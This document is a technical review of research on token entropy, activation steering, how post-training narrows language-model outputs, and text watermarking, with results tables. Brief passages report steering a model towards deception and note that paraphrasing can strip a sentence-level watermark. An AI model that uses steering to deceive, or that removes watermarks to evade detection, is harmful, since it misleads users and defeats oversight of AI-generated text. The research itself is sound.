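The probability of "sad" rises and then falls as steering strength increases, because a token gains probability only while its score is above the current average, and that average rises until it exceeds all but the highest score. The theorems show that most tokens follow this pattern, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. When the output starts near certainty, the curve stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs quickly, so a modest increase in strength can turn a barely noticeable effect into a dominant one.

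In tests on eleven language models, the share of responses that showed the steered concept mostly followed such a curve, although punctuation sometimes took over instead. Real models depart from the simplified one at extreme strengths because they normalise the final hidden state before computing logits. A very large α·v then dominates that state, and the next-token distribution no longer depends on the prompt. Strong enough steering can therefore override an answer even when the model is certain of it. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter".

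The theorems don't establish how much more strength a near-certain prompt needs than an uncertain one, because they derive the curve for one context at a time, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) offers some evidence suggesting that confident answers are also harder to change by steering hidden states. Its measure of how well an answer withstands steering rises with the average probability of the top token and falls with semantic entropy, which is uncertainty about an answer's meaning instead of its wording.

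### An entropy gate for hidden states

If steering has little useful effect at near-certain tokens, a decoder could steer only at the uncertain ones, as selective guidance does. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this on maths problems with a method called HEST, which steers only where the entropy exceeds a threshold (1 nat for the smallest model). A small network learns to order hidden states by the entropy of the model's next prediction, and each edit moves the state towards lower entropy. The training doesn't use correct answers, so the method doesn't directly push the model towards correctness.

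In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's solutions to MATH-500, median entropy was 1.23 nats at the positions above the threshold but 0.075 nats one token later. HEST therefore discards the uncertain prediction, edits the hidden state that produced it and reruns that position before moving to the next token.

The baseline adds a fixed vector at every token, calculated as the average confident state minus the average uncertain state. All runs use greedy decoding.

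| Model | Test | No steering | HEST | Fixed vector everywhere | Median share of tokens HEST edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 38.2 | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.6 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 1.0% |
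| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 2.0% |

The gains are small. Across all six rows, HEST corrected 88 wrong answers and turned 63 right answers wrong. The pooled p-value is 0.050, and no row is statistically significant on its own. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the edits using the smallest model's scores on these same two tests, which favours that model's results.

The large losses in the fifth column could be due to the size of the edits rather than the lack of a gate, because the fixed vector on the smallest model was about five times as large as a HEST edit. In a fairer comparison on MATH-500, applying edits of HEST's size and direction to every token scored 74.0%, against 76.0% with the gate, a difference of ten problems. The fixed direction also scored 76.0% when used with the gate and the smaller size. On this test, where and how strongly to steer made more difference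 than HEST's elaborate choice of direction, though on GSM8K the fixed direction gained almost nothing.

In some problems, a single edit can redirect the solution. In one geometry problem, only 3 of the 189 tokens in the unsteered solution were above the threshold. At the first of them, the model was about to name the wrong angle as the 90-degree angle. After the edit, it named a different angle and eventually reached the correct answer. In most of the other corrected problems, the first token to change was only a choice of wording.

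HEST did not always help more when the model was more uncertain. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, 34% of the smallest model's solutions had at least 25 uncertain tokens, compared with 9% on MATH-500. HEST lowered the OlympiadBench score from 41.4% to 40.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent edits create more chances to spoil a correct derivation. High entropy leaves room for an edit to change the output, but the change can make it better or worse.

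### Triggers that work better than entropy

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing which tokens to steer. Every rule uses the same vector and strength and steers the same share of tokens, so only the choice of tokens differs. The experiments made text from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder.

One entropy rule steers where entropy is high, and the other steers where it has just risen. The paper's own rules, CFP and CLABS, instead measure how closely the hidden state already aligns with the wanted direction. CFP steers the least aligned tokens. CLABS also uses the alignment of recent tokens, so it steers more often when the text has been off target for a while.

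CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than the other rules on both models and all three targets. When the share of steered tokens was smallest, their effect was two to three times that of the entropy rules or random selection. On the emotion targets, steering about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering every token.

A separate test checked whether Gemma still followed ordinary instructions while the vector reduced toxicity. Two language models judged each steered answer against the unsteered one. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text. In every row except the first and last, the decoder steers about half the tokens.

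| Tokens steered | Preferred by GPT-5-mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| Random | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| High entropy | 54.0% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Rising entropy | 50.8% | 55.0% | 29.4 |
| Least aligned (CFP) | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |
| All | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |

The differences in fluency are clearer because the preferences have standard deviations of about 2.5 points. When only a fifth of the tokens were steered, the high-entropy rule had the highest GPT-5-mini preference score, at 58.6%, but it barely changed the behaviour.

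The comparison puts the entropy gate at a disadvantage because the entropy of the current prediction is known only after the model has passed the layer being edited. Eshraghi and colleagues avoid running the model twice by using the entropy from the previous step. In Zhang and colleagues' maths solutions, entropy had usually collapsed one token after a high-entropy token, so a gate that acts one token late would mostly edit states where the model was confident again. Entropy may fall less sharply in ordinary prose, but the experiment doesn't show how well a correctly timed entropy gate would have worked.

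The setup may also favour the alignment rules, because it caps how far any state can point in the steering direction, which sometimes cuts short an edit to an already aligned state. Even so, there is good reason to expect alignment to work better than entropy, since alignment tracks the quality the operator wants to change, such as toxicity or sadness, and entropy doesn't.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) also ignore entropy in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered only the tokens whose hidden states fell on the wrong side of a learned boundary. Both this method and steering every token restored much of the honesty and compassion, but steering only the selected tokens better preserved the models' general abilities and caused less repetition in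 long conversations.

### Fifty behaviours

How well steering works also depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with asking for each behaviour in the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
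|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely for a fifth group, rules of style and format. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for writing in capitals. It also lowered the average coherence of the answers to 49.3, from about 88 with prompting, and their relevance to the question to 44.0, from about 80.

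As the strength grew, ratings typically rose, peaked and then declined. The decline is consistent with the theorems, in which the target concept's probability only rises, because a judge has to recognise the behaviour in readable text and strong steering makes the text incoherent. However, the ranking is sensitive to the chosen strength. In the search for the best strength, character types and style rules reached the highest peaks, above personality traits. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both comparisons.

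Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. They tested whether the distance between the average hidden states of the positive and negative examples predicts steering success, and found practically no correlation (−0.045). They did not measure output entropy, so their study can't show whether entropy explains the variation in success.

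Low starting probability is a plausible explanation for the low scores. Almost any sentence can be worded with more or less warmth or confidence, but a convincing impersonation of Marie Curie has to mention particular facts, and the words for them may start with very little probability. The low scores could equally come from a vector that fails to activate the right knowledge. Measuring how much probability the unsteered model gives to the words each behaviour requires would help separate the two explanations.

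## How post-training narrows the choices left to the decoder

How much probability a decoder can rearrange depends largely on how the model was trained. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot or a reasoning model through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with training on human preferences or automatic rewards. Post-training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so a decoder may have far fewer choices with the models most people use than with the base models in many of the experiments above.

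### Counting the effective choices

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this room with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = e^(H/N).

The branching factor is exp(H/N), where H is the total entropy, in nats, of the model's answers to a prompt and N is their length in tokens. A tree that splits into B equally likely branches at each of N steps has B^N endings, and the branching factor is the B at which this tree has the same total entropy as the model's output. One bit of entropy per token gives a branching factor of 2, and complete certainty gives 1.

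A prompt has too many possible answers to compute the entropy over all of them, so Yang and colleagues sample 50. For short answers, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and take the average. For long answers, they average the negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which needs less memory and converges to the same value as the text grows. They recommend switching to the second method somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. Fifty samples miss many of the rarest continuations, so the estimates are best read as lower bounds.

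The estimate also depends on the sampler. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and they computed entropy after this cut. A 92/8 split between two tokens therefore counts as zero entropy, although the model's own distribution has 0.4 bits. A logit bias applied before the cut could still bring the 8% token back.

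The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in a text the choices are. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model has two equally likely tokens at each of two steps, while another has four equally likely tokens at the first step and only one possible token at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but a decoder that intervenes at the second step has no alternative token to choose in the second model.

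Raw branching factors also can't be used to rank models from different families, because a tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces tends to give a different branching factor for the same variety of content. The same problem weakens Deng and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama, which attributed Qwen's need for stronger steering to its lower entropy per token. Ratios between a base model and its own post-trained version avoid this problem.

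### Post-training, length and surprise

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, texts with banned words and strings of random characters. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the post-trained models, which means 1 to 2.3 bits more entropy per token. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where post-training could lower the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. Post-training affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

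Even with a branching factor of 1.2, a hundred tokens have 26 bits of entropy, as much as a choice among 80 million equally likely texts. The first tokens have a disproportionate effect, though, because they often settle the form of the rest.

Part of the gap at the start may come from uncertainty about what kind of text to write. The post-trained models received each prompt in their chat format, which marks it as a request to answer. A base model might continue the question, answer it or start a list of similar questions. Yang and colleagues repeated the nudging experiment of Fei and colleagues. Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, and the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word wherever the larger model's next word was uncertain. Most of the supplied words came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training mainly steers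 a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains.

In tests on story writing, the stage of post-training that narrowed the choices most varied by model. In one openly released series, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, a loss of 0.79 bits per token, and either of two common preference-training methods then lowered it to 2.17, a further loss of 0.11 bits. In OLMo-2, another open family, fine-tuning accounted for the larger drop in the 7B model (42.3%, against 20.5% for preference training) but the smaller one in the 13B model (14.9% against 25.6%).

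The branching factor also tends to decline as a text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. This happens even with random characters, which have no plot or argument to narrow the possibilities. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own output. They conclude that a model's predictions become more certain simply because it conditions on its own output, while post-training sets the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. On multiple-choice questions, Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had lower branching factors than ordinary instruction-tuned ones at every matched length, including the first tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

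An unexpected message in the middle of an agent's task also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily post-trained models. New information can therefore restore some of the entropy lost earlier in a text.

### How much the sampling settings matter

If a model has few likely alternatives at each step, changing how the decoder samples should have little effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on the science and maths questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with models that reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three sampling settings, the relative drop from the first setting to the third, and the branching factor at the first.

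| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no cut | Relative drop | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% | 1.31 |
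| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% | 1.35 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the result as a drop of up to 31% for base models and typically under 10% for post-trained ones. But one of the three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost 19.8%, slightly more than the 70B base model. Post-training reduces sensitivity within each size, but model size seems to matter about as much.

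The branching factor explains some of this pattern. The 8B instruction-tuned model and the 70B base model have the same branching factor and nearly the same drop. But the two 70B models' drops differ more than fivefold, while their branching factors differ by only 0.03. This is likely because the cut at 90% removes unlikely tokens before the branching factor is computed. Lifting the cut at a temperature of 1 lowers the 70B base model's score by 8.5 points and the 70B instruction-tuned model's by 1.6, so the base model's drop comes largely from the unlikely tokens that the branching factor leaves out. Each score has a reported margin of 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

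Accuracy can stay steady while the output varies, because a model can word its reasoning differently at every attempt and still reach the same letter. A strong model may also recover from an odd token that would lead a weaker one to a wrong answer. The test therefore shows that temperature and top-p have little effect on whether a large post-trained model gets the answer right, but it doesn't measure the variety in wording that a watermark needs.

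Yang and colleagues also cut answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell, especially at the later cut, and they infer that a model commits to a line of reasoning and does worse when it has to leave it. That explanation is doubtful, because if the model samples the new ending with the same settings as the old one, the spliced answers have exactly the same distribution as ordinary answers, and their average accuracy can't change. Something else in the comparison must have lowered the scores. If the scores came from majority votes, for example, answers that share an opening would tend to share its mistakes, and voting would correct fewer of them.

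### Why training for reward uses up entropy

Much preference training and reinforcement learning maximises a reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the ideal solution, which is the tilt from the first section with the reward as the score, applied to whole answers and then built into the weights. A larger β means a weaker penalty. This kind of post-training therefore makes the same trade-off as a decoder, but before decoding starts.

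A small difference in reward can have a large effect. If every answer of one kind receives 0.1 more reward than every answer of another and β is 50, the odds in favour of the first kind grow by a factor of e^5, or 148, which turns an even split into 99.3% against 0.7%. Restoring the even split during decoding would then require a KL divergence of 2.6 bits from the trained model, compared with none from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the choices further because it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If each training prompt has a single target answer, the ideal solution gives that answer a probability of 1.

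Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty for questions on which people reasonably disagree. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, and the penalty grows as the model's mix moves away from it. The best mix is a weighted geometric mean of the target and the mix that reward training alone would produce, the same formula that anchored decoding uses to combine two models. In the example above, with an even target and 80% of the weight on it, the favoured side would end up at 73% instead of 99.3%. Within each perspective, the proportions of answers are the same as under reward training alone. In a preliminary test with two settings, a practical version of the penalty moved the mix of perspectives on one value closer to its target while the model was trained for reward on another.

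On reasoning tasks, falling entropy and rising accuracy go together so regularly that a formula can link them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the score on a test, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants for the model and training data. Since e^H is in effect the branching factor, the formula makes the score a straight line that rises as the branching factor falls. The lowest possible branching factor is 1, so the score can't exceed b − a. A training run that starts at 1.8 and has reached 1.2 has already made three quarters of its possible gain.

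Cui and colleagues interpret this as a trade of entropy for performance, in which performance stops improving when the entropy runs out. They explain the fall in entropy with a covariance rule like the one Zhang, Lei and colleagues proved for tilts, because the tokens that lead to correct answers were usually likely already.

The fit alone doesn't show that lower entropy causes better answers. Both change during training, so they would be correlated even if each had its own cause. Greedy decoding reduces the entropy of any model's output to zero, but an untrained model decoded this way doesn't reach the score that the formula predicts for the end of training. Accuracy therefore depends on which tokens gain probability, not just on how concentrated the distribution is.

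Experiments that change entropy directly support the same conclusion. The curve describes training runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, and Cui and colleagues got better results when they restrained updates on the tokens that drive its collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps entropy from collapsing during training and reports better final performance. If the formula held for every training method, preserving entropy would have lowered the score. More plausibly, a and b depend on the method, and a model needs some uncertainty during training to find better solutions. A model trained this way would also leave the decoder more choices, at least if its remaining uncertainty is among good alternatives.

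### Models without sampling settings

Some developers no longer let customers adjust the sampler. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, and on its successor, Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, released in June, has the same restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists sampling parameters among the settings that return an error.

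The release notes give no reason for the change. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic tells developers to remove the settings and guide the model through prompts instead. A company can remove an option for many reasons, so the change is no evidence about whether the newer models have so little entropy that the settings had stopped mattering.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that if a customer changes these settings on several older models that still accept them, the text may not reliably carry the company's watermark. The warning doesn't explain why the newer models reject the settings.

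The restriction can also mislead anyone measuring decoding sensitivity from outside. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the restricted settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. An experimenter would therefore find that changing the temperature through OpenRouter had no effect, whatever the model's entropy.

### Whether prompts lose their effect too

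If prompts are the control that remains, it matters whether post-training weakens them too. A prompt changes the distribution that the model computes, so it isn't subject to the arithmetic of a logit bias. A model could give the same answer 99% of the time by default and still switch completely when the prompt calls for something else.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples only remind a model of a skill it already has, such as translation. Others contain information it could not have known, such as how one person has answered a survey so far. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to use this new information in-context steerability and measure it with more than 90 tasks, including predicting individuals' opinions and estimating an unknown distribution from a few numbers drawn from it.

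Across 76 comparisons between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7, even though each tuned model was given the best of three prompt formats. Two of the 7 concerned people's preferences among chatbot answers. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, by contrast, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so post-training had not damaged the models' use of examples in general.

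Accuracy often fell only a little compared with how much the underlying probabilities changed. The next table covers one task, predicting a person's answers to some World Values Survey questions from their answers to others. Loss is the average surprisal, in nats, of the person's actual answer.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: instruction-tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum Tuning | Loss: base | Loss: instruction-tuned | Loss: Spectrum Tuning |
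|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

For Gemma, the loss of 1.50 before tuning corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the real answer, and the loss of 4.10 after tuning to less than 2%. The tuned model's first guess is correct nearly as often as before, but the model assigns far less probability to all other tokens. A higher temperature could reduce some of this overconfidence, but it could not restore the lost accuracy because it doesn't change the order of the tokens.

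Spectrum Tuning, the paper's remedy, starts again from the base model. Each training text contains a task description followed by many example outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. Since the same description can precede many different outputs, the model does best by spreading its probability over them in the right proportions. On tasks from sources outside the training data, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy was higher in 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10. The method thus mostly preserves the base model's abilities while making its probabilities better calibrated. It trains models to match distributions, not to hold conversations, so these results don't show that a chatbot can keep the same flexibility.

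### Training a model towards one side

Commercial instruction tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison can't show what weakens the prompt. Dierking and colleagues isolated one possible cause by training models towards a single side of a disagreement about values. Their everyday scenarios each offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. On individualism, for example, one action favours personal choice and the other favours the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such disagreements, then tested them on new scenarios, including some about work and family, which the training data didn't cover.

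The tests measured a model's default, meaning the action it chose when the prompt took no side, and its steerability, the share of scenarios in which it preferred the individualist action when told to be individualist and the collectivist action when told to be collectivist. Supervised fine-tuning moved the default almost entirely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined as training continued. Preference training and reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, and steerability fell further over the same number of steps when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker.

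When steering failed, the model chose the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for. It might have recognised the requested action but not chosen it, or it might no longer have been able to recognise it. To separate these explanations, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the action that expressed a given view. This ability declined at nearly the same rate as steerability, and most steering failures occurred on scenarios where recognition had also failed. Steerability declined later in free-form answers, where some models that no longer picked the opposing action from a list could still argue for it in their own words.

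They then took the Llama-3.1 models in which recognition and steerability had both fallen close to zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90% on new scenarios, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. Because the recognition questions used wording similar to the steering prompts, some of the recovery may be transfer between related tasks. Still, a heavily one-sided default doesn't by itself prevent a prompt from changing the answer, even though it leaves the other answers with very little probability for a logit bias to increase.

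## A maths problem with one right answer and where steering still has room

When a maths problem has one right answer, a good model puts nearly all its probability on that answer. This can leave a decoder as little room as a one-sided model does, but here the low entropy is appropriate because any other answer is an error. The decoder therefore has no harmless alternative to prefer at the answer token. It can still steer earlier parts of the solution or the wording.

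### Three lines of reasoning and two answers

Take the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 again. The solution is 14, and 27 is only the value of the bracket. Suppose the model can begin in three ways:

- With probability 0.5, it divides both sides by 3 and solves for x, which gives 14.
- With probability 0.3, it multiplies out the bracket first, which also gives 14.
- With probability 0.2, it sets out to find the value of the bracket and reports 27.

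One token decides which line the model follows. Once on a line, the model gives that line's answer a probability of 99.9% and the other answer 0.1%.

Once the model has written its reasoning, the entropy at the answer token is therefore only 0.01 bits. Before that, 14 has a probability of about 0.8 and 27 about 0.2 over all three lines, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

The next table shows what a bias of 2, a typical strength for a watermark, does at each place.

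| Where the decoder adds the bias | Chance of answering 14 | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79.9% | 0 |
| On "14", at the answer token | 80.1% | 0.003 |
| On the two good lines, at the fork | 96.6% | 0.18 |
| On the bad line, at the fork | 35.2% | 0.68 |

The variance of the score is 0.16 at the fork and 0.001 at the answer token, so the same bias has far more effect at the fork. A decoder could still reach 96.6% by acting only on the answer, but it would need a bias of 8.5 and a divergence of 1.5 bits, more than eight times the divergence needed at the fork. The text would also make no sense, because working that leads to 27 would be followed by the answer 14.

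The last row shows the risk that a wrong push at a fork can change the output as much as a right one. The decoder usually has no information about which line is good, and an operator who already knew to bias the output toward "14" wouldn't need the model. Steering at the fork helps only if the score can separate good reasoning from bad before the answer appears.

### Uncertainty about wording, method and answer

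The choice among the three lines has an entropy of 1.49 bits. Of this, 0.72 bits come from uncertainty about the answer and the other 0.76 from the choice between two good methods that both lead to 14. Each method also allows many wordings, which can add dozens of bits to a long solution without affecting the answer.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, measure the uncertainty about the answer separately. They sample several solutions to a problem, group those with the same final answer, add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. In the example, this grouping merges the first two lines. For long solutions, it may be safer to count the samples in each group instead, because the probabilities of whole texts differ by many orders of magnitude and a single short solution can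 dominate the sum.

Different interventions use different parts of this uncertainty. A watermark can use uncertainty about wording and method, even when the answer is certain. Steering towards a warmer tone also needs alternative wordings. Steering to raise accuracy needs uncertainty about the answer, and there is none on a problem where the model always gives the same answer.

### How many forks a solution has

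Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured where the uncertainty lies in long solutions. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 1 and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of them and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If the unit is nats, 0.672 is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

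The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest average entropy completed words, code fragments or mathematical expressions. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) also found that logical connectives were uncertain more often than any other category of token.

High entropy shows where the text can branch, but only some branches lead to different answers. With a fifth of its tokens as forks, a 10,000-token solution would have 2,000 of them, and most can't individually decide the answer. HEST, the entropy gate for hidden states, edits only a few tokens, and even there the first change in a corrected solution was usually one of wording.

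Wang and colleagues tested the importance of the forks by setting one temperature for tokens above the threshold and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. This is expected, because a distribution with 99.99% on one token hardly changes when the decoder sharpens it. The more informative result is that moderately raising the temperature at the forks improved the scores, while raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense.

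Their training experiments also support this. Reinforcement learning that updated the model only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy matched ordinary training for Qwen3-8B. It beat ordinary training by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AIME 2025 for the 14B model, and by 7.7 and 11.0 points for the 32B model. Training only on the other four fifths severely reduced performance. In a test on the 14B model, more than 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy before training were still in the top fifth afterwards.

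### Searching at the forks

A decoder can also use the forks without steering towards anything. Beam search keeps several partial texts alive, extends all of them and finally returns the most probable one. It normally explores the same number of branches at every step. The method of Evans and colleagues, EDEN, instead sets the number of branches B from the entropy H:

B = max(1, ⌊B_max · H / ln V⌋),

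where B_max is the largest number allowed, V is the size of the vocabulary and the brackets mean rounding down. A near-certain step gets one branch, which is greedy decoding. With a maximum of 5 and the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, a second branch would require an entropy of 4.7 nats, so branching would be very rare unless the decoder first discards unlikely tokens, as the method allows.

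Evans and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with answers of at most 400 tokens. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of branches explored in brackets.

| Test | Greedy | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 81.5 (1,200) | 80.5 (598) |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 | 29.2 (1,200) | 32.8 (840) |
| HumanEval | 27.0 | 28.8 (1,200) | 31.3 (965) |
| SciBench (science questions) | 4.9 | 6.9 (1,200) | 7.4 (1,018) |

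The margins of error range from 2 points on GSM8K to 7 on HumanEval, so the accuracy advantage over beam search is uncertain. The reduction in computation is clearer. EDEN explored half as many branches on GSM8K but only 15% fewer on SciBench, where the model was right far less often.

The search looks for the most probable text, which may not contain the most probable answer. If the line ending in 27 had a probability of 0.4 and the two good lines ending in 14 had 0.3 each, a perfect search would return 27. Sampling many solutions and taking a majority vote would return 14, which has a total probability of 0.6. In the experiment, voting among five samples scored 78.7% on GSM8K and 30.8% on MATH-500, slightly below EDEN on both.

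### Marking whole sentences instead of tokens

Translation leaves more room for variation than mathematics but less than free writing. A translation has to convey one meaning, which it can do in several ways, but once a sentence has begun, there are few options for each next word. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) found that a watermark can use this variety better by choosing among whole sentences than by choosing word by word.

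Earlier watermarks of this kind turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A secret key divides the possible embeddings into green and red regions, and the decoder samples sentences until one lands in a green region. This fails for translation because all the good candidates mean the same thing and tend to land in the same region. If that region is red, the decoder must output either a bad translation or an unmarked one.

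The new method, SeqMark, samples 50 likely sentences for the prompt and subtracts their average embedding from each candidate. This leaves mostly the differences between candidates, so good translations now fall on both sides of the divide. For good translations of the same text, the subtraction lowered the average similarity of the embeddings from 0.97 to 0.01, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

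The table compares it with the plain green list and SWEET, the entropy gate for code. The last column is an estimate from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of marked and human texts. Quality is the COMET translation score for the first task and pass@1 for MBPP.

| Task | Watermark | Quality | Marked texts detected | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | None | 87.4 | – | – |
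| Translation | Green list | 87.4 | 36.6% | 27% |
| Translation | SWEET | 87.2 | 30.0% | 22% |
| Translation | SeqMark | 87.1 | 77.3% | 23% |
| Code (MBPP) | None | 33.8 | – | – |
| Code (MBPP) | Green list | 15.0 | 31.0% | 4% |
| Code (MBPP) | SWEET | 33.2 | 62.3% | 16% |
| Code (MBPP) | SeqMark | 33.6 | 86.0% | 27% |

On single translated sentences, the two token-level methods detect marked texts barely more often than they flag human ones. SeqMark separates marked from human texts fairly well, but its false positives are still far too frequent for practical use because one sentence provides only one colour check. A paragraph provides more checks. With eight to ten translated sentences and a false-positive rate of 1%, SeqMark detected every marked text, while the green list detected 11% and SWEET 10%. On summaries of news articles, SeqMark also detected every marked text, but at an estimated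 false-positive rate of 23%.

Le and colleagues attribute the advantage to token-level entropy, which they believe underestimates the entropy of the whole sequence. The chain rule from the first section contradicts this, at least for texts sampled from the model, because their token entropies add up on average to exactly the sequence entropy. A better explanation is that choosing whole sentences avoids the noise that near-certain tokens add to a green-list watermark. A green list gains a little evidence at each uncertain token, and this noise obscures it. Choosing a whole sentence combines the uncertainty of all its tokens into a single decision about the sentence's colour. The slower scheme of Christ and colleagues avoids the same noise by generating complete responses until one has the right hash.

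The method has two drawbacks. The detector needs the model and the prompt to recompute the average. A small network that predicts the average removes most of this work, but in a translation test it lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.71. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning can also remove the mark, because similar sentences now have different colours.

### Confident errors

Entropy measures how certain a model is, not whether it is right. Suppose the correct answer is 14, and one model gives 14 a probability of 99% while another gives 27 a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% is on the other number, a logit bias of 2 raises that number only to 7% in both cases. The second model's mistake is therefore as hard to change with this bias as the first model's correct answer.

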